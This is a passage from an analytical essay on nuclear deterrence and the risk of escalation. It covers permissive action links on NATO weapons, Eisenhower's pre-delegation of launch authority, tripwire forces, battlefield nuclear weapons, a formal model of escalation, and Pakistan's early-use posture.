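It is just as hard to say how much the threats influenced the West. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia wanted to keep NATO from intervening directly and to limit the amount, quality and use of Western weapons. NATO stayed out of the fighting, but it would have had good reason to avoid war with a nuclear power even if Putin had said nothing. The limits on weapons are better evidence of coercion. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that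 Russian threats constrained military support under Biden but had backfired by late October 2025, when they failed to intimidate President Trump and did not look credible. By then the president had changed and years of warnings had gone unfulfilled, so it is difficult to tell which did more to weaken the threats.

Russia still uses nuclear threats. Starchak (2026) argues in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization* that Putin cared less about upgrading Russia's nuclear forces than about gaining an advantage over the West, partly by making the nuclear threat stronger. In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that debris photographed early in the year confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, in Ukraine. Anyone tracking such a missile in flight has to guess whether its warhead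 is nuclear or conventional.

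## Locks on NATO's nuclear weapons: control gained and credibility risked

A government can change the risk of nuclear war by changing who is physically able to fire a weapon. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Soldiers can guard the weapon or load it onto an aircraft, but they can't use it until higher authority releases the code. In 1962 President Kennedy decided to put these locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. Schelling argued that a threat becomes more believable when the side making it might lose control. If he was right, the locks should have weakened American deterrence somewhat.

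### What inspectors found on allied runways

In November and December 1960, a group from Congress inspected fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. NATO planned to fight partly with American warheads on allied aircraft and missiles. Congress intended the warheads to stay in American custody until fighting began. But alert aircraft had to be ready to take off at once, so some allied planes stood on the runway loaded with American bombs.

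At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), to which the inspectors belonged, its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled finding "very little real custody" on the American side. He had worried about spies, saboteurs and what he called a colonel's revolt in a country with a shaky government. According to a State Department appraisal of the inspectors' report, they wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, and new ways of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse. (The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, dates the appraisal to about February 1961. The document itself bears a mistaken date in September.)

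Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with the group and later described what he saw. In Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, he recalls a German or Turkish pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. Gizmodo's account has a West German aircraft in 1960 and words Agnew's advice slightly differently. The details come from memory, but records from the time also contain the complaint about custody.

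The inspectors also found that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. A genuine order to fight might never have arrived there, even though a pilot might have been able to take off without permission.

### Always and never

Narang (2020) credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this difficulty the always/never problem. A state needs its nuclear weapons always to work when it wants to use them and never to go off otherwise. Strategists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. Keeping a bomb on a waiting aircraft helps with positive control but makes negative control harder. A lock does the reverse, because it stops a rogue pilot but also a loyal one whose headquarters can't send the code.

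Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* treats civilian control as a third requirement, which can conflict with both readiness and safety. A general might keep the weapons perfectly ready and safe while an elected government had little say over them.

More spending can ease the conflict. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that, for a given number of weapons, a bigger budget could buy more reliable communications and better protection against confusion and mischief. If the order and the code are almost sure to get through, a lock reduces readiness only slightly.

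### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Agnew suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans. The committee recommended the idea in its report, and on 6 April 1961 Kennedy's White House issued a memorandum on securing NATO's weapons against unauthorised use (number 36 in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*).

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw no need for change. When John Pender, a State Department official, read their paper that July, its tone left him with the feeling that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit" without waiting for the president, according to National Security Archive notes reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. By October a task force under General Earle Partridge had reported that commanders had orders not to fire without specific authority from the American commander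 in Europe, but it still recommended locks.

The National Security Archive says that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. By 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume the shipments, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

The main order came on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160. It committed the United States to buy locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options in a memorandum of 29 May. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied alert aircraft, at a cost of about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest,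 which would cost about $23 million.

Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a deranged individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. keeping weapons unusable if an organised group or a foreign power seized them.

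He thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would certainly deter troops from unauthorised use, but it could not fully achieve the last aim. Some bombs and short-range missiles would get simpler combination locks for now, and he had nothing ready for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

The Cuban missile crisis came too early for the programme to have made much difference. Wiesner expected even the smallest option to take until June 1963, and the option Kennedy chose to take until August 1964. In September 1962 the committee was still discussing the funding request.

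On 22 March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, as the title of the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), dated 10 August, postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until officials had considered a feasibility report. In November Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of those covering the locks. A letter to Bundy of 22 July 1964, listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, concerns changes to the installation of locks on various weapons. Weapons that an ally might take therefore received locks before the long-range missiles in the United States, if those missiles received them at all.

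### Eisenhower's authority in advance

Eisenhower had already tried to solve the "always" half of the problem through pre-delegation, authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Without it, a surprise attack on Washington that killed the president or cut him off would leave the forces waiting for an order that nobody could send.

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1956 Eisenhower approved instructions letting air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

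*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed text. Eisenhower tightened the wording himself and wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read it. The instructions described major attacks, such as a missile launch from a submarine or a large assault on American forces abroad, so that nobody could use a border skirmish to justify a nuclear strike. But the assault on those forces did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet bloc tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

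According to the National Security Archive, a commander in that position had to make every effort to consult the president that wouldn't endanger his command. If he couldn't reach the president, he could still strike only the attacking forces, and not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower wanted to keep a battle in Europe from automatically becoming a general war. But if the Soviets had struck the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of the Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union.

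The plan for a president who was dead or missing was cruder. By October 1968 it allowed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Feaver and Geers report that Lyndon Johnson's advisers then recommended choosing between the two countries and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

Pre-delegation looks like the loosened control that Schelling described, but Eisenhower's purpose was different: to make sure that an enemy couldn't escape retaliation by killing him. He kept the arrangement secret, partly because his secretary of state, Dulles, feared that allies who heard of it would try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. The Soviets may have guessed that such authority existed, since one head of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that he had "conditional authority". But Johnson publicly denied it in 1964, which a government wouldn't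 normally do if it wanted to frighten a rival with its loose control.

In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war in response to a substantial Russian military action. Kennedy let Eisenhower's instructions stand, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Three months after the crisis, McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions that were much the same.

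### Locks and advance authority together

Locking the weapons seems incompatible with letting commanders order their use if the president is dead. Feaver and Geers note that a commander acting in the president's place needs everything required to give a valid order, including the means to open the locks. He could then also make an unauthorised attack look legitimate to everyone below him.

Locks and advance authority can coexist if the codes are held at the right level of command. Wiesner wrote that any level could hold them, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If the commander in Europe has both advance authority and the codes, the locks restrain every pilot and battery commander beneath him, but not him. How far locks centralise control therefore depends on who holds the codes.

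### Commanders who feared being disarmed

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the military objection to the committee in September 1962, shortly before he became NATO's commander in Europe. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he expected communications to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and did not want American troops to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He argued that a hurriedly developed device could in effect disarm them.

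Holifield partly agreed. His committee had wanted locks on the weapons that allies would use, but thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships and in purely American hands. Officials had told the committee that the United States should treat NATO members uniformly, a principle that Holifield and Lemnitzer rejected.

Lemnitzer worried that an American colonel who was ordered to fire would be unable to, which would weaken the threat by making retaliation less likely. His argument has little to do with leaving something to chance, since he did not suggest that the Soviets should fear a colonel who might fire without orders.

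Wiesner answered that, if circumstances demanded it, the government could release the numbers to the officers with the weapons and return to exactly the readiness it had without locks. He also thought the simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable. His answer works if somebody releases the numbers before the headquarters is destroyed. There might be no time to do so in a surprise attack, so Lemnitzer's objection is strongest against a system that keeps the numbers far from the weapons in peacetime and has poor communications. He told the committee that new communications systems would be working by the end of the year.

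Locks may also have strengthened the threat by making it politically possible to keep weapons in Europe. Kennedy had halted the transfers because he did not trust the existing controls, and he let the transfers resume once there was a plan for better controls.

### Allies who wanted a veto and feared one

*No Annihilation Without Representation* explains that a veto over American nuclear weapons appealed to Europeans because it might stop the United States from acting against their interests. But they also feared that the United States would veto the use of nuclear weapons in their defence, and a lock with an American code lets it physically enforce that veto.

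The Americans had the opposite worry, that giving fifteen members a say in using the weapons would also give each of them a veto. If each government were 95 per cent likely to approve nuclear use, and they decided independently, all fifteen would agree only 46 per cent of the time. Real allies would influence one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly requiring unanimity can weaken a threat.

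In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that five NATO members should decide on nuclear use by majority vote in wartime. The other three could have outvoted the United States and Britain, which owned the weapons. *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls the scheme scarcely credible. NATO deliberately kept its procedure vague instead. In 1962 the United States promised to consult its allies, if time permitted, about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, but made clear that it would not wait after a massive surprise attack.

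A code is a minor obstacle compared with fifteen possible vetoes. Taylor also advised in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that the president could transfer weapons to allies once hostilities began, under whatever procedures he thought necessary for national defence.

### The risks that a lock removes

A lock acts only on people who don't have the code. The table assumes that a headquarters well above the unit holds it.

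| What might happen | What the lock does |
|---|---|
| A deranged soldier or pilot tries to use a weapon | Probably stops him |
| Troops under attack want to fire without orders | Stops them unless they obtain the code |
| A foreign government seizes a weapon | Hinders it, but the 1962 equipment offered no guarantee |
| A commander with the code and advance authority misreads an explosion | Nothing |
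| The president orders an attack because of a false alarm | Nothing |
| The president deliberately carries out a nuclear threat | Nothing, provided the code arrives |

The lower half of the table contains most of the ways Pauly and McDermott think a threat can leave something to chance.

How much the locks weaken deterrence depends on how large those remaining risks are. Suppose a Soviet attack would create a 20 per cent chance that the president ordered nuclear use and an independent 5 per cent chance that some unit fired on its own. If the Soviets held back, the president would do nothing, but there would still be a 1 per cent chance that a unit fired in the tension of the crisis. The total risk of nuclear use would then be 24 per cent if they attacked and 1 per cent if they held back.

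In Schelling's game, those odds deter the Soviets if they would lose more than about 3.3 times as much from nuclear war as they would gain from a successful attack. Perfect locks change the two risks to 20 per cent and zero, and raise the required ratio to 4. The locks therefore lose deterrence only against a rival whose ratio is between 3.3 and 4, and a rival whose country the war would destroy is unlikely to have a ratio that low. In return, the locks remove a 1 per cent chance of disaster when the Soviets do not attack. In the earlier example with Y at 99, that chance was enough to cancel the whole gain from a successful threat.

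The answer reverses if the president would never give the order. Unlocked weapons then carry a 5 per cent risk if the Soviets attack and 1 per cent if they don't, which still deters a rival that would lose more than about 24 times what it hoped to gain. Locked weapons carry no risk, so they deter nobody. All these percentages are invented, but they show that the case for locks depends on how reliable leaders are in a crisis. Locks seriously weaken brinkmanship if leaders are wholly reliable, but they add safety with little loss of deterrence if leaders are fallible.

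### What Soviet planners could have seen

The calculation also assumes that the Soviets knew the odds. The American papers on the locks are about allies, saboteurs and broken telephone lines, so they are poor evidence of what Moscow knew about the devices, and they don't show that Soviet planners changed anything in response. On pre-delegation, the National Security Archive similarly leaves open whether the Soviets would have cooperated in keeping a nuclear war limited to Europe, as the American instructions assumed they might.

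Even if the Soviets had known everything about the hardware, they could have inferred little about the risk on a given day, because a locked bomb looks the same from outside whether or not its guard has the code. If the Soviets assumed that the guards had the codes, the locks neither weakened American deterrence nor calmed Soviet fears of an unauthorised attack.

A government could try to pressure a rival in a crisis by announcing that it had released the codes that unlock its nuclear weapons, and offering to restore the locks if the rival complied. Narang expects some states to vary their control of nuclear weapons as a crisis develops, which would affect both deliberate and unauthorised use. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns that giving lower-level commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis can lead to nuclear use even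 if neither side has crossed an established red line.

Releasing a code is also easier than taking it back. A guard who has learned the number still knows it after the rival gives way, so the government has to change the code or trust him. Until it changes the code, the rival is not quite as safe as it was before the release, even though it has complied.

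## Forward troops and battlefield nuclear weapons as sources of risk

A government can also create risk by stationing soldiers where an attacker has to fight them. Schelling recalls that when the American government asked Congress for authority to keep army divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued openly that the divisions were there to leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that an attack on Europe would automatically involve the United States, not to defeat a larger Soviet army. People called such a force a tripwire, or sometimes a plate-glass window.

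Schelling thought people misunderstood the tripwire metaphor. They asked whether the wire would work, as if an attack would either certainly start an all-out war or carry no risk of one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he proposed imagining a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of war rises as the enemy moves from one wire to the next. The attacker knows that whether a wire sets off general war is partly outside the defender's control.

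The table imagines a Soviet attack on West Berlin that spends five days at each of three stages, with made-up daily risks.

| Stage | Daily risk of general war | Total risk by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting with the garrison | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fighting over who holds the city | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| An allied armoured column tries to reach Berlin | 2% | 12.3% |

A Soviet government that calls off the attack after five days has run only a one-in-two-hundred risk of war. With a single tripwire meant to trigger certain war, the Soviet government would have no chance to reconsider, and America would have to start a general war or reveal that it had been bluffing. Schelling considered the intermediate stages an advantage because governments misjudge each other's intentions.

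But most of the risk in the table comes from the third stage, which begins only if the allies send the column. An attacker that expects them not to send it can expect to get the city at a risk of at most 3 per cent.

Schelling thought that soldiers can be useful even with no prospect of winning. He suggested that the main aim in a limited war may be to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero, rather than to make sure the war stays limited. In 1958, during a crisis in Lebanon, the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops there before the Soviets had made any move. Schelling believed that the landing succeeded because it was risky. He offered this as an opinion, and the Soviets would also have stayed out if they had never meant to intervene.

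An ally can also use its own troops as a tripwire to draw its protector into a war. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have escaped under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them, even though it might have preferred to have no commitment to Quemoy.

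### Would a fight over a garrison spread?

Schelling expected fighting over the Berlin garrison to develop a momentum of its own, and he helped run games that explored such crises. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), dates the series Schelling organised for the Pentagon to between September 1961 and October 1963. The first four games each involved a crisis over Berlin. A participant in games of this type told WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that he had expected it to be easy to bring two opposing teams to the brink of nuclear war. His first game was meant to study the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, on the theory that the war would go nuclear so fast that the important decisions would be made there, but over many games hardly anything happened at the headquarters.

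This is some evidence that people who make each decision deliberately will stop well short of nuclear war. It is weaker evidence against Schelling's chance mechanism, because a game contains no faulty radar or disobedient commander unless the organisers include one. The players also knew that nobody would die.

### Whether dead soldiers bring their country into a war

The first step in the chain is that the defender reacts to the loss of its troops. A treaty alone leaves the defender's response in doubt, since treaties tend to contain loopholes, and France abandoned its ally Czechoslovakia in 1938. Supporters of small forces argue that a government would find it much harder to do nothing after its own soldiers were killed. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force commits the defender to respond, because of the nationalism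 that exists in every country. By this argument, tripwires have more political power than their low initial cost suggests, even without nuclear weapons behind them.

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast question whether small forward forces deter attack. Their magazine article, *Death Without Deterrence* (2021), describes the usual hope, that the troops' deaths would create pressure to intervene, as "peace through body bags". Their longer study, *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), defines a tripwire force as one too small to change the local military balance, and gives two reasons why it may not deter. The deaths may not create enough pressure to intervene, and even if they do, the attacker may finish its conquest before help arrives.

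To support the first reason, they cite cases in which Americans died and no wider war followed. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after losses in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, without a public backlash. By the end of October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent, which suggests that fear of dying at sea outweighed any desire for revenge.

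Surveys give mixed results. In Michael Tomz's experiment, people read about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain with a story in which terrorists captured British soldiers and four combat pilots died. Neither experiment involved troops stationed abroad as a tripwire. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested that directly in a series of surveys covering various conflicts. According to Reiter and Poast, the effects were small, limited to certain contexts, or absent.

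These surveys measure what voters say about an imaginary crisis, while deterrence depends on what an attacker expects a government to do. The two can differ because leaders influence how the public responds. Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein's finding that a desire for revenge is a latent source of support for war, which leaders can activate through rhetoric. A leader who wants to stay out of a war can play down the deaths. A tripwire therefore leaves the human veto in place, though using it may hurt the leader politically.

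The second reason is that a quick conquest may give the attacker better defensive positions, or economic resources that it can turn into military power, and so make a counterattack less appealing. When Reiter and Poast wrote, NATO had a battalion in each of the three Baltic states, backed by further allied forces and an American brigade in Poland. In a 2016 RAND war game, Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. NATO would then have had to decide whether to start a much bigger war to recover the lost territory, and so would have had the last clear chance to avoid a disaster.

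Reiter and Poast argue that a substantial American force kept North Korea from attacking the South in 1949, and that the small force present in 1950 failed to. They also argue that a large British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany and prevented the First World War, but nobody can check this counterfactual. The Korean comparison is better evidence, but troop numbers were not the only thing that changed between the two dates, because the Communists had also won the Chinese civil war. America did go to war in 1950, which shows that a defender can intervene even after failing to convince the attacker that it would. Schelling thought nobody could confidently have predicted the intervention a month earlier. None of the three cases shows what happens when each side can destroy the other.

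Their best point may be about Berlin, the standard example of a successful tripwire. Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade West Berlin and no discussion of invading it, even as a contingency. In 1961, officials discussed closing the border and how the West would react. The danger may have been so obvious that nobody bothered to propose an attack. But the same records would exist if the Soviets had never wanted the city enough to fight for it, so Berlin doesn't prove that the garrison deterred them.

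These doubts weaken Schelling's version, which relies on chance, less than they weaken the idea of a tripwire that always works. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the loss of a garrison leads to wider intervention, and a 5 per cent chance that the intervention leads to nuclear war. The combined risk is 1 per cent, which by his formula deters a rival that would lose more than 99 times as much from nuclear war as it hopes to gain. If a fast conquest reduces the chance of intervention to 4 per cent, the combined risk falls to 0.2 per cent, and the loss has to be more than 499 times the gain. A quick victory for the attacker therefore weakens the threat considerably but does not eliminate it.

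Reiter and Poast propose solving the problem with forces large enough to change the local military balance. Such forces deter by making an attack likely to fail, so they depend less on the attacker's fear of escalation, but they cost more. Small forces may still be worth having to reassure the ally that hosts them. *Trivial Tripwires?* (2023), by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, is about this kind of reassurance, but an ally's confidence doesn't show whether the attacker is worried.

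### Nuclear weapons close to the front

Schelling extended his argument to short-range nuclear weapons in "Nuclear Strategy in Europe" (World Politics, 1962). In Pollack's summary, placing these weapons far forward was valuable mainly because it made it more believable that a Soviet invasion would lead to a local nuclear exchange and then to a strategic one. Its value had little to do with winning a land war.

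Dulles had given a different justification in 1957. He hoped that "tactical" nuclear weapons would let countries near the Soviet Union stop a full-scale conventional attack, so that the Soviets would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war themselves. Schelling noticed that Dulles did not count the defender's own use of these weapons as nuclear war. Unlike Dulles's justification, Schelling's does not require the weapons to be able to stop an attack in order to deter it.

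By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. According to Arms Control Wonk, Schelling's reasoning entered official NATO thinking within a few years of his article, but as a justification for weapons that were already there. Unlike the Soviet battlefield warheads in Cuba, these weapons were not secret, so they could at least have influenced Soviet decisions.

Short-range nuclear weapons are dangerous because they have to be near the fighting to reach their targets, where an advancing army may capture or destroy them within days. Their commander therefore has a reason to ask for permission to fire early, and the national leader has to answer before he knows how the battle will go. He may lose the weapons if he refuses, but if he agrees he may start a nuclear war over an attack that his conventional forces could have stopped.

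The pressure to fire nuclear weapons before losing them is stronger for an officer at the front than for a president. The officer may see that he is about to lose his only means of defence, but a president with thousands of other weapons loses little if the enemy overruns one battery. The president would feel comparable pressure only if the enemy threatened a large share of the arsenal. The danger at the front can lead to nuclear war without the president's decision only if someone nearer the front is able to fire.

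Preparing for battle makes unauthorised use of nuclear weapons more likely. Units have to move the weapons out of their depots and disperse them so that one strike can't destroy them all, which puts more people in charge of them. If each of 100 units had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of firing without orders, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.5 per cent. Coded locks prevent this only while the codes are kept away from the units. Some people wanted looser control to strengthen deterrence. Schelling mentions serious proposals to give nuclear weapons directly to German troops, on the grounds that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them and that the Soviets knew this.

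Damaged communications also add to the risk, because a headquarters that loses contact with its units can't tell them that the enemy has stopped or that a report of a nuclear explosion was false. Units that already have weapons and codes may then act on old orders or their own guesses.

Conventional fighting can also damage communications needed to control nuclear forces. Schram draws on the political scientist Barry Posen, whose book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) examined how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it. An army might attack its enemy's command systems only to win the battle. If the enemy also needs those systems to control its long-range nuclear forces, it may fear that it is losing the ability to retaliate, and take drastic steps while it still can. Leaders normally feel less pressure to act quickly when their second-strike forces are secure,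 but such attacks can make those forces seem insecure.

A government could create this danger on purpose. *Threading the Needle* lists several ways to do it, such as keeping conventional and nuclear weapons at the same bases or running both through the same command network. An attacker then can't destroy one without threatening the other. But if the attacker doesn't know that the two are connected, the arrangement makes war more likely without deterring the attack.

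The RAND strategist Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, thought that fears of accidental war were exaggerated. He argued that the Soviets understood the horror of general war as well as the Americans did, and pointed to their caution over Berlin and their retreat over Cuba. He found it hard to imagine what could lead them to risk a major offensive in Europe. If he was right, battlefield nuclear weapons were less dangerous than they seemed, but the additional risk they created was also less necessary to deter the Soviets.

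### How the balance of forces changes the risk

In Powell's 2015 model, using more force always makes nuclear war more likely. Schram instead assumes that the risk depends on how long the fighting lasts. Evenly matched wars tend to last longer than one-sided wars, so there is more time for accidents and attacks on command systems.

The model describes a war with two hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The rate of nuclear escalation is n. It is higher when the states are accident-prone, when they let subordinates or automated systems make launch decisions, when they fight near nuclear installations, or when they use battlefield nuclear weapons. The rate at which the war ends conventionally is

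α/(p(1 − p)),

where p is the defender's chance of winning if the war stays conventional, and α sets how quickly wars end. (This α has nothing to do with the α in Schelling's formula for accidents, which measured how indiscriminate a threat is.) The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates:

n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))).

Take α = 0.25 and n = 0.001, with time measured in months. If the sides are evenly matched, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the conventional rate is 1 a month and the nuclear probability is 0.001/1.001, or about 0.1 per cent.

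| Defender's chance of winning | Average length of war | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 days | 0.02% |
| 50% | 30 days | 0.10% |
| 90% | 11 days | 0.04% |

The weakest tripwire force produces the least nuclear risk, because the attacker overruns it and the fighting stops. Schelling expected the defender to send more troops, which would bring the sides closer to equality and lengthen the war. So a garrison creates much danger only if the defender chooses to reinforce it, and Reiter and Poast doubt that the defender would.

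In Schram's model, the defender first decides how strongly to arm, which determines p. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Deterrence requires that the defender be willing to fight and that the challenger expect to lose by fighting.

Suppose that each side values the disputed place at v, pays c for each month of war, and loses N in a nuclear exchange. Schram allows these to differ between the sides, but equal values keep the arithmetic short. The defender gains on average from fighting if

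αv/(1 − p) > c + nN,

and the challenger gains from fighting if

αv/p > c + nN.

The right-hand side is the losses from a month of fighting, including the nuclear danger. Raising n increases these losses for both sides, which frightens the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. Which effect matters depends on which side is closer to changing its mind.

In the table, c is 3, N is 1,000, and α is still 0.25. It compares a place that both sides value at 10 with one that both value at 4, first without nuclear risk and then with n at 0.001.

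| Value to each side | Chance of winning needed to deter, without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk | Result if the defender's chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 62.5% | Nuclear risk turns war into peace |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | Nuclear risk turns peace into surrender |

When the place is worth 10, the defender is willing to fight either way but has difficulty discouraging the challenger. The added risk does that, so the defender needs fewer troops. Schram thinks West Germany was such a case.

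When the place is worth only 4, the challenger would rather stay away than fight, with or without nuclear risk. A defender with a 70 per cent chance of winning is willing to fight if there is no nuclear risk, which deters the challenger. Once there is a risk, the defender would rather give way. The challenger knows this and takes the place without a fight, even though it fears nuclear war just as much as the defender does. At that level of force, the chance of a nuclear exchange would be less than one in a thousand.

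This brings back the problem of credibility in extended deterrence. Making a conflict more dangerous cannot replace conventional forces if the defender has doubts about fighting for the ally. Schram suggests this problem may help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Using them would have raised the risk of a wider nuclear war, and the United States might have had to send even more conventional forces to make the war seem worth fighting. There were other reasons for restraint, and the model can't show how much this one mattered.

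In the model, raising n always makes war less common, but some wars are avoided because defenders surrender. Counting wars would therefore overstate how well nuclear risk protects allies.

The results depend on the assumption that n stays fixed while the fighting continues. Schram leaves to later research whether a heavier first strike or faster decisions increase the risk of escalation. Posen's argument gives a reason to worry that they do. An army trying to win quickly may attack command systems whose loss would alarm a nuclear power, so a short war could be more dangerous than a long one.

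### Coercing with a limited victory

*Threading the Needle* describes a limited conventional threat that works by leaving the rival no way to stand firm. The rival would lose the battle, so it must make a concession or escalate.

The challenger needs an operation that can succeed within limits on its location, targets, size and duration. These limits leave fewer opportunities for accidents and show the rival that the challenger's aims are modest. The challenger also needs a strong ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so that the rival can't credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons.

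The argument addresses a weakness of tripwires, since it relies on a threat that a leader would want to carry out. But coercion still involves nuclear risk. The rival accepts defeat because fighting on would be too dangerous, partly because nobody could be sure of controlling a larger war. The challenger keeps its own operation limited and leaves the rival to decide whether to take the next, riskier step.

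Sparing a rival's command posts or missile bases reduces the risk of escalation but makes winning harder, so *Threading the Needle* predicts few opportunities for this kind of coercion. A weaker state can reduce them further by threatening to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, as Pakistan does with its short-range Nasr missile. The challenger then has to find an operation big enough to defeat its rival but too small to provoke a nuclear response.

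## Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use and who controls the weapons

Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and early, if India attacks it with its stronger conventional forces. In *Posturing for Peace?*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2010) calls this posture asymmetric escalation and compares it with two others that regional nuclear powers have used. Under assured retaliation, a state threatens to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Under a catalytic posture, it hints at its nuclear capability to alarm a powerful third party into intervening. India has kept to assured retaliation, while Pakistan switched from the catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, the year both countries tested nuclear weapons.

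A state that plans only to retaliate can keep its nuclear weapons under central control and far from the front, if enough would survive an attack. But if it plans to use them to stop an invasion, it must be able to fire within days, perhaps from units that are losing contact with headquarters. Asymmetric escalation therefore makes the always/never dilemma especially severe.

### A missile for use against an invading army

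The weapon most closely tied to this posture is Nasr, a truck-mounted ballistic missile. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives its range as 70 kilometres, which is too short for strategic targets inside India. Pakistan therefore apparently intends it for Indian troops on the battlefield. The paper estimates that Pakistan has about 170 warheads in all. Much of what outsiders know about the purpose of these weapons comes from Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. In 2015 he said that Pakistan built Nasr because some people in India were looking for a way to fight a conventional war despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

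Kidwai had in mind "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan for a fast and limited invasion. As he understood it, India would send in eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, within two to four days, and stop before Pakistan had sufficient cause to use nuclear weapons. Destroying Indian cities was an implausible response to such an attack, much as massive retaliation had been an implausible way to defend Berlin. Nasr gave Pakistan something smaller to threaten. Pakistan calls the wider policy full spectrum deterrence. It wants weapons of every yield and range, which Kidwai described as "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", so that a nuclear response is possible at every level of war with India.

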